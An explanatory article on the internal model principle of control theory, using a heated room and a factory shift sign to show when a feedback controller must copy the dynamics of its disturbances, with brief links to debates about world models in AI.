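# Whether a feedback controller contains a model of its environment

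## Thermostats, feedback and the meanings of "model"

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts to reduce the difference. Room thermostats, cruise control in cars, and the governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed all work this way. Cyberneticians and control theorists have disputed since about 1970 whether such a controller must contain a model of its environment, and philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers later joined the dispute.

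A thermostat raises the question in its simplest form. One on a living-room wall holds the air at 20 °C through a mild afternoon, a frosty night and a week of rain. It has no outdoor sensor and gets no forecast, yet the heater puts out more heat on cold days than on mild ones, and by about the right amount. Does anything in the thermostat represent the weather?

### One room, three controllers

The question is easier to handle with numbers. Suppose the temperature of the room obeys

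dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 0.5u

where T is the temperature indoors and T_out the temperature outdoors, both in °C, t is time in hours, and u is the heater's power in arbitrary units. The first term is heat leaking through the walls: a room at 20 °C with 10 °C outside and the heater off starts to cool at 1 °C an hour. The second term is the heater, which warms the room by half a degree an hour for each unit of power. When the two cancel, the temperature stands still, so holding 20 °C takes a power of 0.2(20 − T_out). That comes to 2 units when it is 10 °C outside and 4 units when it is 0 °C.

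Control theorists call the thing under control the *plant*, here the air in the room. The *controller* is the device that acts on the plant, here the thermostat with its heater switch. The *environment* is the outside source of disturbances, here the weather. The controller can influence the plant but not the environment. Much of the literature calls the environment the *exosystem* and includes in it any signal the controller has to follow, such as a timetable that lowers the wanted temperature at night. The *error* is the wanted temperature minus the actual one. The *state* of any part is what one needs to know about it now, besides its inputs, to work out what it does next. The room's state is a single number, T. Only some controllers have a state of their own.

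The simplest thermostat is an on-off controller. It turns the heater fully on when the room is too cold and off when the room is too warm, with a small gap between the two switching points to prevent rapid switching. When it is 10 °C outside, a heater of 6 units that comes on at 19.5 °C and goes off at 20.5 °C repeatedly runs for about half an hour and then stays off for about an hour. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater runs for about an hour and stays off for about half an hour. The error stays small but never settles at zero, and the controller's only state is the position of its switch.

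A proportional controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the present error and has no memory. Its well-known flaw is that it can't hold a room at a target of 20 °C on a cold day, because the heater is off when the error is zero. The room settles somewhat below 20 °C, where the remaining error is just large enough for the heater to replace the heat the room loses. With 2 units of power per degree of error, the room settles at about 19.1 °C when it is 10 °C outside and about 18.2 °C when it is 0 °C outside.

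To fix this, engineers add a running total of past error, called integral action, which makes the controller a proportional-plus-integral controller. The heater's power then depends on both the present error and the total, which rises while the room is below 20 °C and falls while it is above. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles in steady weather, it settles at exactly 20 °C. This is called *perfect regulation*, meaning that the error goes to exactly zero and stays there. The total stays at whatever value keeps the heater at the power the day requires, such as 2 units or 4.

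All three controllers use *feedback*, meaning that they act on the error. The alternative is *feedforward*, which acts on a direct measurement of the disturbance. For example, a controller with a thermometer outdoors and none indoors could set the heater by the rule u = 0.2(20 − T_out). This works well as long as the leak stays the same. If an open window doubles the leak from 0.1 to 0.2, the rule still sets the heater to 2 units on a 10 °C day, and the room cools to 15 °C with nothing to correct the error. In the same room, the proportional-plus-integral controller keeps increasing the power until the temperature is back at 20 °C, without any reading from outdoors.

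### Four things "contains a model" can mean

In the weakest sense, a controller contains a model of its environment if their states are *correlated*, so that someone who observed one could better guess the other. Wet umbrellas in a hallway are a model of the rain in this sense. A commenter, SilasBarta, made this idea precise in the discussion of *Without models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong in which Richard Kennaway denies that thermostats contain models. SilasBarta proposed that a controller has a model of its environment exactly when the two share mutual information, which means that being given the controller shortens the message needed to describe the environment. Any thermometer passes this test, and so does a thermostat if we count its temperature sensor as part of it.

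In a stricter sense, *copied dynamics*, a controller contains a model if some part of it changes by the same rule as the environment. This rule, the dynamics, determines how each state leads to the next. If each state of the environment is paired with a state of the controller and both run for an hour, the states they reach are also a pair. A watch shut in a drawer keeps in step with the sun in this way, even though nobody looks at it. The wet umbrellas don't meet this definition, because they dry at their own pace whatever the weather does next. This is the sense of "model" in the internal model principle, the theorem of control theory that is central to most of the dispute. Its users differ on how detailed the copy has to be. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, requires a faithful copy, in which different states of the environment always go with different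 states of the controller. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, let the model lump many states of the modelled system into one.

Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that neither of these is enough. A model has to be a *stand-in*, which means that it yields predictions about the thing modelled and that somebody or something uses those predictions to guide its actions. He also leans towards requiring that a model run offline to some degree, so that it keeps reproducing the environment's behaviour after input from the environment has stopped. The river pilot who taught the young Mark Twain had such a model, since he steered by the shape of the river in his head and ignored the one before his eyes. A stand-in differs from copied dynamics mostly in being used. The watch in the drawer becomes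 a stand-in when someone takes it out and uses it to plan to be home before dark. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who held that an inner working model of reality lets people foresee events and so saves them time, expense and sometimes their lives. Wonham quotes both Craik and Twain's pilot to introduce a theorem about copied dynamics, and one of the points in dispute is whether the theorem establishes a model as full as the pilot's.

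In the last sense, *attribution*, a device has a model if an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs. When a man presses the lift button on the fourth floor and then takes the stairs, his neighbour can say that the lift thinks someone is waiting there, and everything the lift does until its doors open will fit that description. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines this sense mathematically. The observer assigns to each internal state of the device a set of outside conditions that the device "believes" possible. The assignment is consistent if, after every action and sensor reading, the new set contains every condition that a careful reasoner starting from the old set could not rule out. The new set may contain other conditions too, because the reasoner is allowed to forget information. Observers can make different assignments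 for the same device, but only those that are consistent with its actual behaviour.

Virgo and colleagues use a pair of phrases from the cognitive scientists Seth and Tsakiris to distinguish two of these. A controller with copied dynamics *is* a model, because it behaves like a simplified version of the thing modelled, while a controller to which an observer can assign beliefs *has* a model. The standard of success differs too. In their example, a good thermostat keeps the room between 19 °C and 25 °C, so the on-off controller qualifies, as does the proportional one when it is 10 °C outside. If the standard is perfect regulation, both fail and only the controller with the running total succeeds.

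### A model of what?

Even with the meaning of "model" settled, the thing modelled can vary, and in the room there are three candidates.

A model of the plant is a model of how the room responds to heat and cold. The equation above is one, and most of its information is in the numbers 0.1 and 0.5. It can be used to calculate how warm the room will be in an hour, given the weather and the heater setting, but not to predict the weather. Writing the feedforward rule required a model of the plant, because the 0.2 in that rule is 0.1 divided by 0.5. The rule failed when the window was open because that ratio no longer matched the room.

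A model of the disturbance describes how T_out changes. The rule for steady weather is that T_out stays constant, and the rule for the daily cycle is that it rises and falls once every 24 hours. The model leaves out walls and heaters, so the same model would work for the greenhouse next door. The internal model principle concerns models of this kind. The environment in the theorem need not be a real object. Wonham, quoted by Baltieri and colleagues, called it a "convenient fiction" for specifying which signals the controller has to handle.

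AI researchers mostly use "world model" to mean an internal means of predicting what will happen, usually in response to actions. A world model of the room would have to cover the weather, the walls and the heater together, and perhaps the people who open windows. This term is also used loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) notes that in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward, a world model captures both the state of the surroundings and the effect of actions on it. The paper's own definition doesn't require the effect of actions. Under that definition, a robot vacuum cleaner whose network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan has a world model, even if it can't work out where a left turn would take it.

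These three objects are easily confused because writers use the same terms for more than one of them. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, use "internal model" for brain circuits that compute what a movement should feel like, which are models of the body, the plant. They also use it for the part of a regulator that duplicates the dynamics of outside signals, which is a model of the disturbance. Wonham glosses the exosystem as the "outside world", which excludes the room. Virgo and colleagues use "environment" for everything beyond the agent, including the room. SilasBarta's argument on LessWrong also depends on this wider usage, because the thermostat's sensor gives direct information about the air in the room and only indirect information about the weather.

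### The answers on offer, and how AI came into it

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, and concluded that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its surroundings. The internal model principle, which followed in the mid-1970s, makes a narrower claim. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates it in modern terms: under suitable hypotheses, perfect regulation against a given class of signals requires the controller to embed a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. Kennaway holds that a thermostat contains no meaningful model, and that the only model involved is in its designer's head. Thobani accepts the theorem but thinks its definition of a model is so permissive that the result is no evidence for models in the stand-in sense. Virgo and colleagues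 hold that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial.

The dispute has spread beyond control engineering, perhaps because the theorems found readers in other fields. Thobani gives examples. In 2013 the psychologist Martin Seligman and his co-authors cited Conant and Ashby as proof that the brain must build and use a model of its surroundings, meaning one that can simulate possible futures. In a 2020 paper of advice to graduate students, the roboticist Christopher Atkeson cited both theorems as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) discusses thermostats and AI world models together.

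The internal model principle is attractive for AI because, if good performance required a model, researchers could infer the model from performance before looking inside the network. They disagree over whether large neural networks only imitate their training data or build some model of the processes behind it. Li and colleagues connect the answer to safety and reliability, since people often want to know whether good performance will carry over to situations outside the tests. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they are organised inside, call a result that would allow this kind of inference a selection theorem. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, an essay from the Dovetail research fellowship, examines whether the principle is a selection theorem. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a separate proof of a result of this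 kind, for agents that can pursue many different goals. Li and colleagues do not infer a model from performance. They point out that a program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would not be helpful to say such a program had a model of the game.

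## The proof for linear systems: a perfect regulator reproduces the disturbance

The internal model principle concerns controllers whose perfect regulation is *robust*, meaning it persists despite small changes in the system's parameters. The original theorem has an undisputed proof for *linear* systems, in which doubling every input doubles the response and the effects of separate inputs add up. The room is linear as long as the heater stays within its limits.

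Wonham writes that research at Bell Telephone Laboratories had given linear feedback a sound mathematical basis by the 1930s. Feeding back the error could make it small, but only if the controller reacted to it very strongly, which engineers call high gain. Adding a model of the signal to be tracked brought the error to zero at moderate gain, and the integrator was the familiar example of such a model. This did not settle whether a different controller could bring the error to zero without a model.

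Researchers at the University of Toronto settled this question for linear systems in the 1970s. *Synthesis of multivariable regulators* (Francis, Sebakhy and Wonham, 1974) already had the phrase "internal model principle" in its subtitle. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), Francis and Wonham proved that a regulator that keeps working despite small parameter changes must feed back the regulated quantity and contain, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics behind the disturbances and reference signals. Their 1976 paper in *Automatica* extended the principle to weakly nonlinear systems with constant disturbances. Davison, working in parallel, gave a recipe as well as a proof in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems* (1976). He showed that every robust controller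 consists of a generalised integrator, which he called a servocompensator, and a second device that serves only to keep the loop stable.

### A day with no error

A heated room illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the outdoor temperature follows a 24-hour sine wave between −5 °C and 5 °C, and a controller holds the room at exactly 20 °C. The heater's power then has to swing between 3 and 5 units once a day. But the controller's only input is the error, which is zero all day. The controller still has to output a sine wave with the right period, size and timing, so some part of it must be able to produce a 24-hour sine wave without any input.

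Control theorists call this task *output regulation*, and *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) turns the observation into a definition. A regulator has the "explicit internal model property" if it can generate every control signal the task might require while the error is identically zero.

Steady weather requires less of the controller. At a constant 0 °C outdoors, it has to put out 4 units with no input, which requires only a memory that holds a number. A dial set to 4 at the factory would do the same on that one day, so the exact statement of the theorem has to rule this out.

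### Signals and their poles

The proof for a single loop uses the Laplace transform, which replaces a function of time, f(t), with a function of a new variable s:

F(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) e^(−st) dt

The Laplace transform turns calculus into algebra. Differentiating a signal becomes multiplying by s, apart from a term for the starting value, and integrating it becomes dividing by s. The room's differential equation becomes an algebraic equation that one can solve for the temperature.

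A constant signal c becomes c/s. A ramp that rises at a steady rate c becomes c/s². A signal that decays as e^(−at) becomes 1/(s + a). A sine wave of frequency ω becomes a fraction with denominator s² + ω², and its amplitude and phase affect only the numerator.

The values of s that make the denominator zero are the signal's *poles*, and they determine its long-run behavior. A pole with a negative real part produces a term that decays, while one with a positive real part produces a term that grows. A single pole at zero produces a constant, and a pair at ±iω, where i is the square root of −1, produces a steady oscillation. So "the error goes to zero" means that every pole of the error has a negative real part.

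Poles also give a precise meaning to "whatever generates the signal". Every constant solves the equation dw/dt = 0, and the starting value of w determines which one. Sine waves of frequency ω solve the pair dw₁/dt = ωw₂ and dw₂/dt = −ωw₁. The textbook chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* notes that this generator fixes the frequency but leaves the amplitude and phase free. All the signals from one generator share its poles but differ in the numerator.

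### The derivation for one loop

Żak (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle*, gives the derivation in about a page. Write the plant as a fraction Np/Dp, the ratio of the transform of its output to the transform of its input. For the room this is 0.5/(s + 0.1). Write the controller as Nc/Dc and the reference signal as Nr/Dr. The error E is the reference minus the plant's output, and the plant's output is the error passed through the controller and then the plant. Solving for E gives

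E = [Dp Dc / (Dp Dc + Np Nc)] × Nr/Dr

The error's poles can come from the roots of two polynomials. The roots of Dp Dc + Np Nc are the closed-loop poles, which all have negative real parts in a stable design. The roots of Dr are the poles of the reference signal, and because that signal persists, their contribution to the error doesn't decay unless the factor Dp Dc in the numerator cancels them. So in a stable loop the error vanishes only if Dr is a factor of Dp Dc, which means that the plant and controller together contain the poles of the signal's generator. The controller has to supply any of these poles that the plant lacks.

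Żak's examples show that the copy is necessary but not enough. With the plant 1/(s + 2), the controller 1/s follows a constant reference exactly, but it ends up lagging a ramp by a constant 2, because a ramp has a double pole at zero and the loop has only one pole there. A double integrator, 1/s², supplies the missing pole but makes the loop unstable, so the error grows without limit. Replacing the numerator 1 with s + 1 makes the loop stable again, and the error on a ramp goes to zero. Davison includes a separate stabilising device for such cases.

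For the weather the algebra comes out slightly differently, because the disturbance reaches the temperature through the plant. The part of the room's error that comes from outdoors is

E = −0.1 Dc / [(s + 0.1) Dc + 0.5 Nc] × T_out(s)

The plant's denominator no longer appears in the top of the fraction, so only the controller can cancel the weather's poles. For example, a perfectly insulated room keeps whatever temperature it has, which gives it its own pole at zero. That pole lets a proportional controller bring the room to exactly 20 °C, but it doesn't cancel a steady disturbance. If someone switches on a fan that draws out enough heat to cool the room by 1 °C an hour, the controller u = 2e lets the room settle at 19 °C.

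A more general version fits on one line. *A fractional representation approach to the robust regulation problem for SISO systems* (2017) (SISO means one input and one output) takes a controller c to contain an internal model of a generator Θ if

Θ = α + βc

for some stable α and β. Since α and β contribute only things that die away, whatever persists in Θ has to come from c. For constant weather Θ is 1/s, and the controller 2 + 1/s passes with α = −2 and β = 1. The purely proportional controller c = 2 fails, because no combination of stable terms adds up to 1/s.

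The single-loop algebra is easy once someone has set it up. The work in the Toronto papers went into handling systems with many inputs and outputs, and into showing that robust regulation requires the controller to reproduce the disturbance. The online essay *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* reports a teacher's opinion that the result is trivial and probably obscure for that reason. Specialists know it well, though, and *The linear regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* (2026) calls it "a primary tool in control theory".

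### Why a well-chosen constant will not do

The proportional controller u = 2e left the room at 18.18 °C when it was 0 °C outside. The room needs 4 units of power to stay at 20 °C on such a day. Adding this amount as a fixed bias, so that u = 2e + 4, makes the room settle at exactly 20 °C. This is perfect regulation without an integrator or any other memory of past errors.

It lasts as long as the weather does. For a bias b and a constant outdoor temperature, the error settles at

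(2 − 0.1T_out − 0.5b) / 1.1

With b = 4, this is zero only at T_out = 0. At −10 °C the room falls to 19.09 °C. A change in the house can also make the bias wrong. If the leak through the walls grows by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11, the room settles at 19.82 °C even at T_out = 0, the temperature the bias was chosen for.

Replace the bias with the accumulated error, so that u = 2e + ∫e. If the total starts at zero and the room at T₀, the transform of the error is

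E = [(20 − T₀)s + 2 − 0.1T_out] / (s² + 1.1s + 0.5)

The pole at zero is gone, and the terms from the two remaining poles, at about −0.55 ± 0.44i, both decay. The outdoor temperature now appears only in the numerator, so it affects the error over the first few hours but not its final value, which is always zero. Changing the leak to any other positive value leaves the loop stable and the final error at zero, and so does any positive change in the two gains.

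The theorem needs robustness as a premise because without it the conclusion is false. The biased controller is one counterexample. Bin and colleagues give another, a system that outputs the target value whatever its input. It regulates perfectly but contains no copy of anything. Requiring robustness also rules out the insulated room, which reached its setting because of the plant's own pole. If that room leaks heat at a rate of only 0.001 and it is 0 °C outside, the temperature settles 0.02 °C below its setting. A robust controller must therefore contain its own copy, because the plant's copy is lost if the plant changes at all.

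Davison's version of the theorem allows any change in the plant, provided the loop stays stable. The controller's copy of the disturbance, however, must be exact. An integrator that loses 1% of its total every hour leaves the room 0.04 °C too cold when it is 0 °C outside. That error is small, but the theorem requires it to be exactly zero.

Robustness makes feedback necessary as well. *Output regulation and internal model principle* describes a controller with "full information", which reads the state of the environment directly. Its designer solves two equations in advance. One gives the condition the plant must be in for the error to be zero, and the other gives the input that keeps it there as the environment changes. In the room the answers are T = 20 and u = 0.2(20 − T_out), the feedforward rule that failed when someone opened a window. It failed because the power the room needs depends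 on the leak, and a controller that reads only the outdoor thermometer puts out the same power whatever the leak is. That power can be right for at most one value of the leak. The controller therefore needs an input that depends on how the room responds, such as the room's temperature. This is why Francis and Wonham conclude that the controller needs both feedback of the regulated variable and the model.

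### Adding the daily cycle

An integrator copies only the generator of constant signals. If the outdoor temperature swings by 5 °C either side of 0 °C every 24 hours, the controller u = 2e + ∫e no longer achieves perfect regulation. The room temperature keeps swinging by about 0.25 °C either side of 20 °C forever, because the integrator's output lags behind the changing value needed to cancel the disturbance.

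The controller needs the same poles as the swing, which are at ±iω, with ω = 2π/24 per hour. Adding the term k·s/(s² + ω²) supplies them. This term is an oscillator with a natural period of 24 hours, and the error drives it until its output has the right size and timing to cancel the swing. A standard stability test shows that in this room the loop is stable for every k above zero. With k = 1, the size of the error halves about every day and a half, so after a couple of weeks a thermometer would read 20 °C day and night.

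| Controller | 0 °C outside | −10 °C outside | daily swing of ±5 °C around 0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e | 18.18 °C | 17.27 °C | 18.18 ± 0.44 °C |
| 2e + 4 | 20 °C | 19.09 °C | 20 ± 0.44 °C |
| 2e + ∫e | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 ± 0.25 °C |
| 2e + ∫e + oscillator | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

Unlike the integrator, the oscillator must have the right period. If it is built for a 25-hour day, again with k = 1, the room's temperature swings by about 0.02 °C forever. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, regard this need for calibration as the main obstacle to applying the theory more widely. They point out that the integrator needs no calibration and is the reason most industrial controllers exist. For disturbances that are not constant, the theorem requires an exact replica of the generator, which they call unrealistic in practice. Bin and colleagues likewise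 note that the linear regulators of the 1970s cannot deal with uncertainty about the exosystem. The theorem guarantees robustness to changes in the plant only while the generator stays fixed.

Outdoor temperature typically rises faster after dawn than it falls at night, so even if every day were identical, the pattern would also contain sine waves with periods of 12 hours, 8 hours and so on. The controller needs a separate oscillator for each one to make the error exactly zero. Real weather also includes disturbances, such as cold fronts, that belong to none of these classes.

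One remedy is an adaptive controller, which estimates the frequency as it runs. In effect it treats the frequency as another unknown constant, so the copy now includes a generator of constants for the frequency. Sepulchre and colleagues are wary of this because, in their reading of the field's history, adaptation has made controllers less robust. They would rather require less accuracy from the controller. Many different swings of a pendulum cross the vertical at the same moments, so a controller that has to get only the crossings right could use a rougher model. They say that no theory of this kind exists yet.

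### High gain instead of a copy

An engineer who can accept a small error can do without the copy by keeping the controller proportional, u = Ke, and raising the gain K. At 0 °C outside, the error settles at 2/(0.1 + 0.5K) degrees, which is 1.82 °C for K = 2, about 0.2 °C for K = 20, and about 0.02 °C for K = 200. The error never reaches zero, but 0.02 °C is far below what a person in the room would notice. High gain also works on the daily swing, and the engineer doesn't need to know the period.

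However, the controller reacts just as strongly to everything else, including sensor errors. At K = 200, a sensor that reads a tenth of a degree low makes the controller call for 20 extra units of heat, five times what the room needs when it is 0 °C outside. A heater limited to 6 units goes from off to full power within 0.03 °C, so in practice the controller is an on-off controller. Delay is a worse problem. If the thermometer's reading arrives three minutes late, the loop becomes unstable once K exceeds about 63, and at that gain the error is still 0.06 °C. The controller u = 2e + ∫e easily tolerates the same delay and settles at exactly 20 °C.

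One can see the internal model as high gain applied only at selected frequencies. An integrator has infinite gain for constant signals and modest gain for fast ones. The oscillator has infinite gain at one cycle a day and less on either side. High gain shrinks the error, and infinite gain eliminates it at those frequencies. Because the gain can stay lower elsewhere, the loop needs what Wonham calls "only moderate average loop gain".

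The theorem applies only to controllers whose error is exactly zero. A controller that keeps its error within a hundredth of a degree may have no internal model, and on a steady day you could not distinguish it from a zero-error controller with an ordinary thermometer.

### More than one room

Suppose a house has two rooms, each with its own heater and temperature setting, but only one integrator, which accumulates the sum of the two errors. The integrator's output stops changing when the errors add up to zero, so one room can stay a degree too warm while the other stays a degree too cold. Weighting the errors differently only changes which pairs of wrong temperatures go uncorrected. Each room therefore needs its own integrator, even though both face the same weather.

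This is why Francis and Wonham wrote of a "reduplicated" model. In Davison's recipe, the servocompensator consists of identical subsystems, one for each output to be regulated. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) proves a modern version for a broad class that includes infinite-dimensional systems. A controller that stabilises the loop solves the robust problem with p outputs if and only if it contains p copies of the generator. A constant takes one state and a daily sine wave takes two, so the controller needs three states for each room and six for the pair. In *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026), a signal that is a polynomial of degree N in time requires a chain of N + 1 integrators for every error the controller has to remove.

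*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), where MIMO means several inputs and outputs, proves that the internal model is necessary even when the controller has only reference signals to track and no disturbances to reject. A thermostat in a house sealed off from all disturbances would still need a generator of constants if it had to robustly reach every temperature its owner might choose.

Davison shows that robust regulation requires at least as many independent inputs as outputs, so one radiator can't hold two rooms at two arbitrary temperatures. He also shows that the controller must be able to measure the regulated outputs. The plant must also let the needed signal through. A loudspeaker wired through a capacitor can't hold its cone a millimetre forward, because the capacitor passes no steady current, and an integrator in the controller would wind up forever without effect. When these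 conditions hold, Davison finds that a robust controller exists for "almost all" linear systems.

### What the controller has copied

In the finished room controller, the accumulated total z obeys dz/dt = e, where e is the error. When the error is zero, this becomes dz/dt = 0, the equation that generates constant weather, and the oscillator obeys the equations that generate a 24-hour sine wave. So the controller contains copies of two rules of change, "stays the same" and "goes round once a day". The values it holds at any moment come from past errors.

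The controller's copy of the outdoor temperature swing does not include the causes of the weather. Suppose a bakery shares a wall with the room and its ovens warm that wall in a 24-hour sine wave. The same oscillator can cancel the bakery's heat unchanged. If the outdoor swing and the bakery act together, their effects add up to a single 24-hour sine wave, and the oscillator settles to match the sum. The controller does not distinguish between the two sources, but a forecaster would need to, since the ovens might stop on Sundays.

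The copy doesn't contain the plant either. The numbers 0.1 and 0.5 don't appear in u = 2e + ∫e, and the gains 2 and 1 work for a wide range of rooms. The plant does affect the copy's values because, strictly speaking, the controller reproduces the heater power that offsets the weather, and a leakier room needs more of it.

Some controllers contain a model of the plant, and the vocabulary makes them easy to confuse with the ones in the theorem. *Output regulation and internal model principle* builds its error-feedback controller around an observer, which simulates the plant and the exosystem together and uses the error to correct the simulation. That controller models both the room (the plant) and the weather (the exosystem), but the theorem requires only a model of the weather.

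The *Smith predictor*, named after the engineer Otto Smith, is a scheme for controlling plants with a delay. If hot water takes twenty minutes to reach a radiator, the controller simulates the room as it would behave without the delay, acts on the simulated temperature, and corrects the simulation when the real reading comes in. The controller's model is of the plant, including the delay. Wonham's short history mentions the predictor between the integrator and the theorem, as a scheme that incorporated an internal model, and a reader could easily mistake all three for the same idea.

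*Internal model control*, a design method common in the process industries, also runs a simulation of the plant beside the real one. It subtracts the simulated temperature from the measured one, treats the difference as the effect of the disturbance, and computes the heater setting from an approximate inverse of the plant model. *The linear regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* uses the similar term "internal model controller" for a different design, a controller with a copy of the exosystem.

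The theorem still applies to such designs. Take internal model control for the room, with an exact plant model and an inverse slowed by a lag of one hour. Written out as a rule from error to heater power, the whole arrangement reduces to

u = 2e + 0.2∫e

The simulation of the room reduces to a ratio between two gains. The only other part left is an integrator, which the designer did not deliberately include and which generates the constant signal that represents unchanging weather.

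## The general proof and the assumptions it needs

Many real devices are not linear. An electric heater gives out heat proportional to the square of its voltage, so doubling the voltage quadruples the heat. Suppose a controller sets this voltage on a day when the outdoor temperature swings by 5 °C either side of 0 °C. The room still needs between 3 and 5 units of heat, but the voltage has to follow the square root of that curve. The square root is mostly a 24-hour sine wave, with small ripples that have periods of 12 hours, 8 hours and so on. An integrator plus a 24-hour oscillator can't produce those ripples.

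Bin and colleagues describe how control theorists dealt with such cases. An error-driven controller has to generate the input that holds the error at zero, and in a nonlinear plant this input can be a distorted version of the outside signals. If the distortion is a polynomial, a limited number of extra oscillators can generate the added frequencies, but a square root would need infinitely many. The designer can instead keep the one integrator and the one oscillator and pass their sum through a square-root circuit. The controller then still contains the rule "goes round once a day", and only the way it turns its state into a voltage has changed.

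This suggests looking for a theorem about rules of change, whatever equations express them. Wonham (1976) proved one for abstract automata, machines that step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. Hepburn and Wonham (1984), in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*, treated systems whose states form a smooth curved space, such as the circle formed by a pendulum's angles. According to Bin and colleagues, these results mainly covered constant signals, and Isidori and Byrnes later allowed for general ones. Huang, Isidori, Wonham and colleagues (2019) ended their tutorial *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience* with an abstract theory for a large class of systems. Bin and colleagues therefore regard the principle as a "mold" for many theorems.

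The version in Wonham's 2018 note is the easiest to follow, because it uses only sets and functions. He makes two assertions:

- Error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model.
- Robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

The first assertion is much easier to prove because error feedback is one of its premises, whereas it is part of the conclusion of the second.

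### A sign that follows the shifts

A small example is enough to illustrate the whole proof. A factory works in three shifts, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a sign at the gate should show the current one. The environment's state e is the number of the current shift. It cycles from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, so its rule is "add 1, modulo 3". The controller is the sign, and its state c is the number it shows. The example has no separate plant, which is acceptable because Wonham sees no need to distinguish sharply between controller and plant.

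At each change of shift the sign moves on by one place plus the error:

c → c + 1 + (e − c)  (mod 3)

The target is e = c. If shift 0 is on and the sign shows 2, the error is 0 − 2, which is 1 modulo 3, so the sign advances two places, from 2 through 0 to 1. The shift has also changed to 1 by then, so the sign is right. The rule also corrects the other five wrong combinations in one step, because it always sets the sign to e + 1, the number of the next shift. Once the sign is right, the error is zero and the rule reduces to c → c + 1, so the sign continues to match the shifts without any input.

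### The four conditions

The proof works with the *total state*, which is the combined state of the environment, the plant and the controller. In the factory, it is the pair (e, c), and there are nine possible pairs. A single rule takes each total state to the next.

Wonham's condition of *internal stability* requires that the system, wherever it starts, end up after finitely many steps in an *attractor*, a set of total states that matches the environment's states one for one. In the factory, the attractor consists of the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). On the attractor, the environment's state determines the states of the controller and the plant, however they started. Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra and the rest of the system to an "attentive but passive audience".

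*Perfect regulation* means that the whole attractor lies inside the target. The target can be larger than the attractor, and the system can pass through the target and leave again. If the heated room is at exactly 20 °C on a 0 °C day while the controller's running total is still zero, the room is on target for an instant and then starts to cool at 2 °C an hour.

*Error feedback* is the condition that, on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The heated room meets this condition even in the instant before it cools, because the running total changes at a rate equal to the error, which is zero. Bin and colleagues' equations show that without this condition, the controller may not need to generate the right input by itself. If it also measures something other than the error, it may still receive a changing signal while the error is zero, and it then only has to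 convert that signal into the right input.

Finally, *detectability* requires that any two different states on the attractor eventually lead to different controller states. Suppose the factory has a red crew and a blue crew that alternate daily, and the environment's state includes the crew as well as the shift. The environment now has six states, but the sign goes through the same sequence whichever crew is in, so detectability fails. To fix this, Wonham replaces the environment with its "observable factor", which here means ignoring the crews and going back to three states. So the theorem guarantees a model only of the features of the environment that eventually affect the controller.

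The original 1976 proof expresses feedback and observability in terms of lattices. A lattice here is a collection of ways to sort the same states into groups, ordered from finer to coarser. *Algebraic Preliminaries*, a chapter of the textbook *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, calls such ideas a primitive but useful way to capture the information in a feedback loop. Error feedback can be expressed with two sortings of the total states on target, one by the controller's present state and one by its next state. The condition holds if any two total states in the same group in the first sorting are also in the same group in the second.

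### The three-part conclusion

From these four conditions Wonham derives three results.

While the system is on target, exactly one rule determines the controller's next state from its current one. To apply the rule to a controller state, we take any total state on target in which it occurs, run the system for one step and read off the new controller state. Because of error feedback, every choice of total state gives the same result. In the factory, the rule is "add 1".

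This rule *commutes* with the environment's rule, which means that the order of stepping and looking makes no difference. Suppose shift 1 is on and the sign shows 1. If the whole system takes a step and you then look at the sign, it shows 2. If you look at the sign first, you see 1, and applying the sign's own rule to 1 also gives 2. The rules commute because of how the controller's rule was found, since the attractor lies inside the target and the system never leaves it.

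The map from environment states to controller states is also *injective*, or one-to-one, meaning that no two environment states share a controller state. If two did, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases, because its next state depends only on its present one. Detectability rules this out. The copy is therefore faithful as well as correctly timed, and anyone who knew the map could work out the shift from the sign.

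In this theorem, having an internal model means that all three of these results hold. They concern only behaviour on the attractor. The theorem does not cover how the controller reaches the attractor, or how its states relate to the environment's before then.

### A device with no memory

To see what error feedback contributes, suppose the sign is replaced with a camera pointed at the shift board in the factory office and a screen at the gate. The screen always shows the right number, so regulation is perfect, yet the device has no memory and contains no copy of the rota. If someone cuts the cable, the screen goes blank. The error-driven sign would keep showing the right number, because a dead cable gives it the same input as zero error.

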